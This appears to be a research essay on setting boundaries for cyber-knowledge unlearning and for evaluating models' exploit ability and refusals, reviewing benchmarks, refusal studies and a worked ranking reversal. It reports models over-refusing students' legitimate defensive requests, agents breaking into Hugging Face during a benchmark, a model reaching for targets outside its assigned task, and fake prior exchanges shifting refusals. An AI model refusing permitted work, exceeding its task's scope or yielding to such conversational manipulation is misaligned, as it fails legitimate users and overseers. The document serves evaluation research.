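The table shows where text about the invented flaw would fall under each kind of boundary. Expert taxonomies have two rows because sorting text by attack stage produces different sets than rating its danger and benefit.

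| Source of the boundary | Level 1: how this class of flaw arises | Level 2: which function in which version | Level 3: a proof of concept that crashes the program | Level 4: a dependable exploit with delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control list | Retain | Retain | Retain | Forget the delivery tool and the notes, if unpublished |
| Disclosure rules | Retain | Forget until publication, then retain | Forget until publication, then retain | No clear rule |
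| Expert attack stages, as in WMDP | Mostly neither | Mostly neither | Forget, if it includes a procedure | Forget |
| Expert ratings of danger and benefit | Retain | Retain once a fix is out | Retain when it serves to check a fix | Forget |
| A model given only the word "cybersecurity" | Forget | Too specific to appear | Uncertain | Forget, if the model agrees to write it |

**Export-control lists** are the worst source because they exclude published information, which would leave the forget set almost empty. A company could try to collect unpublished exploit notes from security firms, but it might then need a licence to share them with its own foreign engineers. The lists are more useful for checking what a public benchmark may contain, which is how WMDP used them.

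**Disclosure rules** fail as a target for unlearning because there is nothing to forget until the details are public. A boundary that moves every week would also require repeated unlearning, and Barez and colleagues note that each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have already damaged, so the losses add up. Refusal rules like those of Pan and Wang suit a moving boundary better, because a developer can delete a rule on the day the details become public.

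Disclosure does produce good retain material, though. Published security notices and patches explain real flaws in the language defenders use, and the people who released them had already decided that everyone should have them. Adding them to the retain set would fill some of the gap Wikipedia left, if developers can keep them from reteaching the model what it is supposed to forget.

**Expert taxonomies** are the most promising source, but attack stages aren't enough by themselves. They identify which topics to cover but put fuzzing tutorials and malware instructions in the same set. Ratings like those of Linder and colleagues would allow a finer choice. The developer could forget passages that contribute a lot to an attack and offer little defensive benefit, retain those with the opposite ratings, and leave disputed passages out of both sets. Unlearning could still affect what the model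 knows about the disputed passages, so the developer would have to test for that.

However, Linder and colleagues designed their ratings for requests, and some of them don't apply to passages in a training set. For example, experts can't rate how often legitimate users request a passage, because users don't request training text. Experts would also have to agree on thousands of passages, and they already disagree about a few dozen requests.

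**Model-generated definitions** can supply the volume of examples needed, but they are too broad when the model is given only the name of a subject. Models are much better at expanding on experts' examples than at writing the definition themselves. Experts could write a few hundred pairs, such as a test that confirms a patch and an exploit for the same flaw, and a model could turn each pair into many variations.

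The resulting narrow target would cover reliable exploits, delivery and perhaps attacks on specialized systems such as power grids, but exclude finding flaws. Developers would give up on preventing level 2, but the evidence suggests they can't remove that ability without seriously damaging the model's programming skills.

Penetration testers would still lose something they need. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users the original, which would fit the access tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI already have. A jailbreak of the public model would then yield less, because the knowledge would be harder to reach even if the jailbreak got past the classifiers. This would hurt skilled people without approval, including independent researchers who can't get the highest tiers. A company can loosen a classifier that blocks them by mistake, but if it has removed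 the knowledge from the public model, it has to change that model or give them access to the original.

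## Which boundary works for evaluation?

The companies' access tiers also complicate evaluation, because the same model can score well or badly depending on the tester's access. As of 5 November, GPT-6 Astra ranked 45th out of 48 entries on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching bugs, scoring 41.07%. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The low score probably reflects refusals, which Vals AI counts as failures. Astra spent only about four minutes on each test, a third as long as GPT-6 Sol, which came second.

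Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36% in its ordinary form and 74.58% in an entry marked "CVP", presumably for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Access alone can therefore change a score by 19 points.

### What a model can do and what it agrees to do

Evaluators measuring a model's ability need a boundary between results, such as crashing a program and taking it over. They can often check the result by running the model's code, regardless of who asked for it or why. Evaluators measuring refusals need a boundary between requests the model ought to refuse and those it ought to answer. That boundary usually depends on permission, target and purpose, which evaluators can't determine by running code.

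If Mythos 5 beats Fable 5 on a cyber test, the difference comes from the safeguards and not from skill, because Anthropic built both from the same model.

Refusals also make ability harder to measure. If a model solves s of n tasks and refuses r others, its success rate without refusals would lie between s/n and (s + r)/n. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both ends of this range for a test of 60 biology questions. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI's warning threshold for the test is 80%, so Astra exceeds it only if refusals count as correct. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which is the cautious choice for judging danger. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, which makes sense for a customer who wants to know what the product will do.

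The rule for counting refusals can differ even within one study. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses two sets of security tasks. In the offensive set, it counts a refusal only if the agent also failed the task. In the defensive set, it counts any refusal, even if the agent later found the answer. The two refusal rates are therefore not comparable.

Testing ability is simpler with the restrictions lifted. OpenAI measured Astra's exploit-writing with the access it gives Daybreak Blue users, and for some of its biology tests it also used a version of the model without refusal training.

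### What counts as success

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP are cheap and easy to mark, but a model can recognise the right answer about memory errors and still be unable to exploit one. Hands-on tests give the model a computer and some software, then check what it achieves.

*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the main task, an agent receives a description of a flaw and the vulnerable source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The agent passes if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one. This task is at level 3 of the invented flaw.

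A crash like this doesn't prove that the agent triggered the described flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that an input may set off a different defect that also behaves differently in the two versions. If the invented library's maintainers fixed two bugs in one update, an agent could pass by finding the wrong one. This is a problem for measuring how well models reproduce reported bugs, but it matters less for measuring danger, since the agent has still found a real bug.

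CyberBench uses newer flaws and gives the agent less help. For about half the tasks, the agent gets the source code but no description, so it must find the flaw as well as trigger it. For the other half, it gets a working crash and has to write a patch. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) combines finding, triggering and patching in one benchmark of 920 flaws. Patching scores are useful because they measure help to defenders, which tests of attack skills leave out.

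To test level 4, Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 has strong defences, and Lee and Brumley left them all switched on. The agent receives the patch and a short description. Its score depends on how many of 16 steps it completes, which fall into five stages:

1. Run the faulty code.
2. Trigger the flaw.
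3. Gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox.
4. Gain control over memory outside the sandbox.
5. Take over the program and run commands.

A program checks each step. For example, to test whether an agent can read protected memory, it hides a random number there and checks whether the agent's code retrieves it. An agent therefore can't pass just by claiming success, as it might if another AI model graded it. *ExploitGym* (2026) is larger, with 898 tasks covering ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, but according to Lee and Brumley it gives only a pass or a fail, decided by an AI model.

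In ExploitBench, the agent already knows where the flaw is. In Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, the model gets a goal and current, real products with no planted flaw, and must find a flaw itself. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 14%.

| Benchmark | What the model gets | What counts as success | Results from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
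| CyberGym | Source code and a description of the flaw | A crash in the old version but not the fixed one | Mythos Preview: 83.1% |
| CyberBench | Source code alone, or source code with a crash to fix | A crash, or a patch that stops it without breaking anything else | Top entry, a model called Wonder: 80.36% |
| ExploitBench | Source code, a description and the patch | Up to 16 steps, ending with running commands | Mythos Preview ran commands on 18 of 41 flaws; Astra later scored 100% |
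| FrontierCyber | A goal and current products | Reaching the goal | Astra: 63% of easy tasks |

The CyberGym figure comes from the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, which took it from Anthropic's April system card. The site warns against comparing it with results in the original CyberGym paper, which used only 300 of the tasks.

### Crashing a program and taking it over

Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in the spring. All of them could usually reach the faulty code and often triggered a crash, although they rarely did so for flaws in one part of V8. Of these models, only GPT-5.5 took over the program. It did so with one flaw, and could run commands only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, which wasn't publicly available, ran commands using 18 of the 41 flaws.

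GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were close at finding flaws but far apart at exploiting them. The same is true of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. An evaluator who counted crashes might therefore have concluded that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equally dangerous, and some people did conclude something like this. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, so those benchmarks couldn't show the gap in exploit-writing. Some of the early commentators had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

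The gap on ExploitBench had closed by September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score for Astra. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen material about the benchmark's flaws in training, so it built a private version with 20 newer ones. Astra again wrote working exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. ExploitBench can't show whether a later model is stronger than Astra, because Astra already has a perfect score, so evaluators will need harder tests.

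Testing the same model on different tasks can lead to different conclusions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 11 long simulated attacks but only 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. The model did about as well on FrontierCyber's easy tasks (14%) as on the medium ones (15%), so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for a model.

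### Official danger levels

OpenAI has two relevant levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

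Both conditions go beyond level 4 of the invented flaw, because they require the model to succeed against many systems or to run a whole attack. They also go beyond ExploitBench, in which the flaw is already known. OpenAI therefore relied partly on its experts' tests, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Somebody still had to judge that success on these targets counted as success against "many" critical systems.

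Anthropic summarises Opus 5's cyber results by comparison, placing the model above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5. Comparisons are easier to test than a word like "many", but they don't show how dangerous any of the models is.

Anthropic also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where an agent has to complete several stages of an attack. The institute has graded shorter tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them, from apprentice to expert. Most people can understand such a scale, but someone has to decide at which level a model is too dangerous to release.

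### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* examines 2,390 requests from students who were protecting live systems from professional attackers in an American competition. Because all the students were defenders, the study counts every refusal as a mistake.

The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to secure systems against attack (43.8%) and analyse malware (34.3%), and never refused requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

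Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Among requests with attack vocabulary, the rates were 50.0% and 28.7%. The published percentages imply that only about ten requests had both features, so the 50.0% rate is uncertain.

Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they knew that a request looked suspicious. To check this, the researchers had the mentions removed and tried the requests again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is decent evidence that the mention itself causes some refusals, but it isn't conclusive, because the one rewritten request in the paper still refers to a "cybersecurity challenge" and has other changes in wording.

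The 12.2% is probably too high. The researchers counted refusals with an automatic search for phrases such as "I can't help", which also included vague or watered-down answers. In a check of 200 responses, the search classified 50% as refusals, but three of the researchers read the same responses and classified 35% that way. The models are also old, so the study is better evidence that models can make this kind of mistake than of how often today's models make it.

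### Agents that almost never refused

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* appears to show the opposite problem. Under its framework, agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always agree to attack obvious practice targets, and decide based on context for all other targets.

The researchers gave eight models 20 tasks, five times each, on real websites from the four forbidden sectors. They inserted their own vulnerable pages into the test so the agents had something to exploit. Six of the models refused at most 5% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% and GPT-5.1 Codex 21%. Only 18 of the 800 attempts ended the way the researchers wanted, with the agent examining the target, recognising it as real and then refusing.

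The same models often refused when they should have helped. The researchers also put crude practice pages behind the web addresses of real sites, to see whether agents would notice that the target was fake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of these harmless tasks but none of the realistic ones. Its refusals clearly didn't track danger. (The instructions for the two sets of tasks also differed, which probably explains part of this.)

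Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for usefulness, at 74%, largely because it rarely refused. Its low refusal rate counted against it on the realistic tasks. A model that never refused would get full marks for willingness in one half of this benchmark and zero in the other.

### The same request in different conversations

Both studies treat a model as if it had one refusal rate, but its answer also depends on the earlier conversation. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, built 3R-Bench from 150 questions posted on a public security forum. Three experts divided the questions equally into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. The researchers then recorded whether each of eight models refused, helped partially or helped fully, or whether the provider blocked the request before the model could answer.

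When asked directly, the models gave full help with 75.3% of the ambiguous questions. This fell to 57.8% when the researchers first inserted a fake exchange in which the model refused the same question, and rose to 81.0% when the fake exchange showed it agreeing. In a smaller repeat, the models again gave full help more often after a fake agreement than after a fake refusal, but no more often than when asked directly.

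A different experiment led up to the request in small steps, starting with an explanation and ending with a second proof of concept, roughly as an attacker might split up a task. On 75 questions from all three groups, the rate of full help fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, although one might expect this approach to make models more helpful. Some models did respond to the direction of the conversation, but they also became less helpful with benign questions. Two of OpenAI's models became more helpful overall.

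GPT-5.6 Sol classified all the answers in these experiments, including its own. Human experts checked 200 of the classifications and agreed with them, which reduces the concern about a model grading its own answers.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| | Which requests | Which answer counts as right | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | Students defending networks | Help, always | Models refused 12.2% |
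| Agent framework, realistic tasks | Attacks on critical sectors | Refuse, always | Six of eight models refused 5% or less |
| 3R-Bench | Questions from a public forum | Depends on the experts' label | Full help with ambiguous questions ranged from 57.8% to 81.0% |

A refusal rate of 12.2% is too high in the first study and one of 5% is far too low in the second because the studies measure responses to different kinds of request. The first counts refusals of legitimate defensive work, while the second tests tasks that its researchers think models should refuse. The models and set-up also differ, since the first study asked 2024 models single questions and the second used newer models as agents.

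But the labels are open to dispute, because the two studies give opposite labels to similar requests with similar explanations. One student in the competition asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. That request counts as legitimate because of where it came from. 3R-Bench includes a question from someone who wanted to test their own website's defences against password guessing. The experts classified it as high-risk because of what the answer would enable, and decided that a model should refuse it.

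The agent framework draws the boundary by target instead. A model following it would refuse to help a hospital's own security team, even though Anthropic's Specialized Access exists partly for authorised tests of critical infrastructure.

Evaluation results depend on which requests are chosen as well as how they are labelled. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes in the system card that it builds some of its jailbreak tests from prompts designed to fool earlier models, which makes those models look worse.

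### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two models, A and B, receive the same 100 requests about the invented flaw. They refuse as follows:

| Requests | A refuses | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at level 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 at level 3, a proof of concept that crashes the program | 27 | 3 |
| 20 at level 4, a dependable exploit with delivery | 19 | 16 |

One evaluator thinks that models should refuse levels 3 and 4. Another thinks they should refuse only level 4. Each gives a point for every correct refusal and every correct answer:

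- Refuse levels 3 and 4: A scores 50 + 27 + 19 = 96, and B scores 50 + 3 + 16 = 69.
- Refuse only level 4: A scores 50 + 3 + 19 = 72, and B scores 50 + 27 + 16 = 93.

A leads by 3 points on the requests with agreed labels. The models differ by 24 points on the disputed requests, and the boundary determines which model that difference favors. With the same answers, A therefore wins by 27 points under one boundary and loses by 21 under the other. The ranking reverses whenever the difference on disputed requests is larger than the difference on the rest.

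Both evaluators could be right, for different users. Under Anthropic's tiers, model A's behavior is better suited to the public, and model B's to verified defenders.

In 3R-Bench's real data, which of two models looks more willing to help similarly depends on whether blocked questions count as refusals. On the 50 ambiguous questions, MiniMax M2.5 refused 8 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none, but OpenAI's filters blocked 10 before Sol could answer. Counting blocks is the better measure of the product, because a user gets no help either way, while leaving them out is the better measure of the model. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, also argues that refusal rate alone misranks models in biology.

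### What an evaluation should publish

Readers can't interpret a refusal rate or a cyber score without knowing the boundary behind it. Evaluators should publish at least:

- The requests and their labels, or a description and some examples if the full set would be dangerous.
- Who chose the labels and on what basis, such as the user's role, the target or the content of the answer.
- How often the labellers disagreed, with separate results for the disputed requests.
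- Counts of full help, partial help, refusals and provider blocks.
- The access tier, and any earlier conversation the model saw.
- For tests of ability, what information the model received, what counted as success, and the score with refusals counted both ways.

Separate results for disputed requests would probably help most, because readers could then apply their own boundary. Evaluators tend to leave these requests out. Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which all three experts agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the cases where a boundary matters most. (Agreement that a question is ambiguous still leaves open how a model should answer it.)

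Evaluators also have to set the limits of the test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running ExploitGym. OpenAI has since built a test that places tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. A model can fail this test without receiving a harmful request, so a refusal rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

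### The four boundaries as tools for evaluation

An export-control list is of little use for measuring capability or testing refusals. Whether an exploit needs a licence can depend on who is buying it and whether it has already been published, and neither affects how hard it was to write. For testing refusals, the list could supply only a few clear cases, such as the sale of an exploit-delivery tool to a buyer who has no permission to use it.

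Disclosure rules help evaluators test a model's ability, though they can't show which requests it should refuse. Published and patched flaws are fairly safe to use, and their publication dates show whether a model could have read about them in training. Vals AI and OpenAI switched to newer flaws. The rules also cover what to do when a model finds a new flaw during a test, as Astra did twice. OpenAI is reporting those two flaws to the software's maintainers.

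Expert taxonomies work best for measuring ability, provided that a program can check the categories. ExploitBench is in effect a taxonomy of this kind, since experts chose the steps and a program can check whether a model completed each one. This avoids much of the disagreement that affects expert ratings of requests. However, it works only for results that a machine can observe, so it can't measure how useful an explanation would be to an attacker.

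For refusals, experts still have to supply the labels, and they should base them on ratings of danger and benefit, like those of Linder and colleagues, rather than on attack stages. Evaluators would need a separate set of labels for each access tier. They should also test the kinds of request that practitioners complain are being refused, such as exploiting a flaw to confirm that it is serious.

Models are useful for classifying thousands of answers once people have written the rules and checked a sample. They are a poor source for the labels themselves, because an evaluation built on one model's labels would give higher scores to other models that classify danger the same way. If that model labeled every crash test as an attack, A would win the comparison above, and readers couldn't tell from the published score that the labels were open to dispute.
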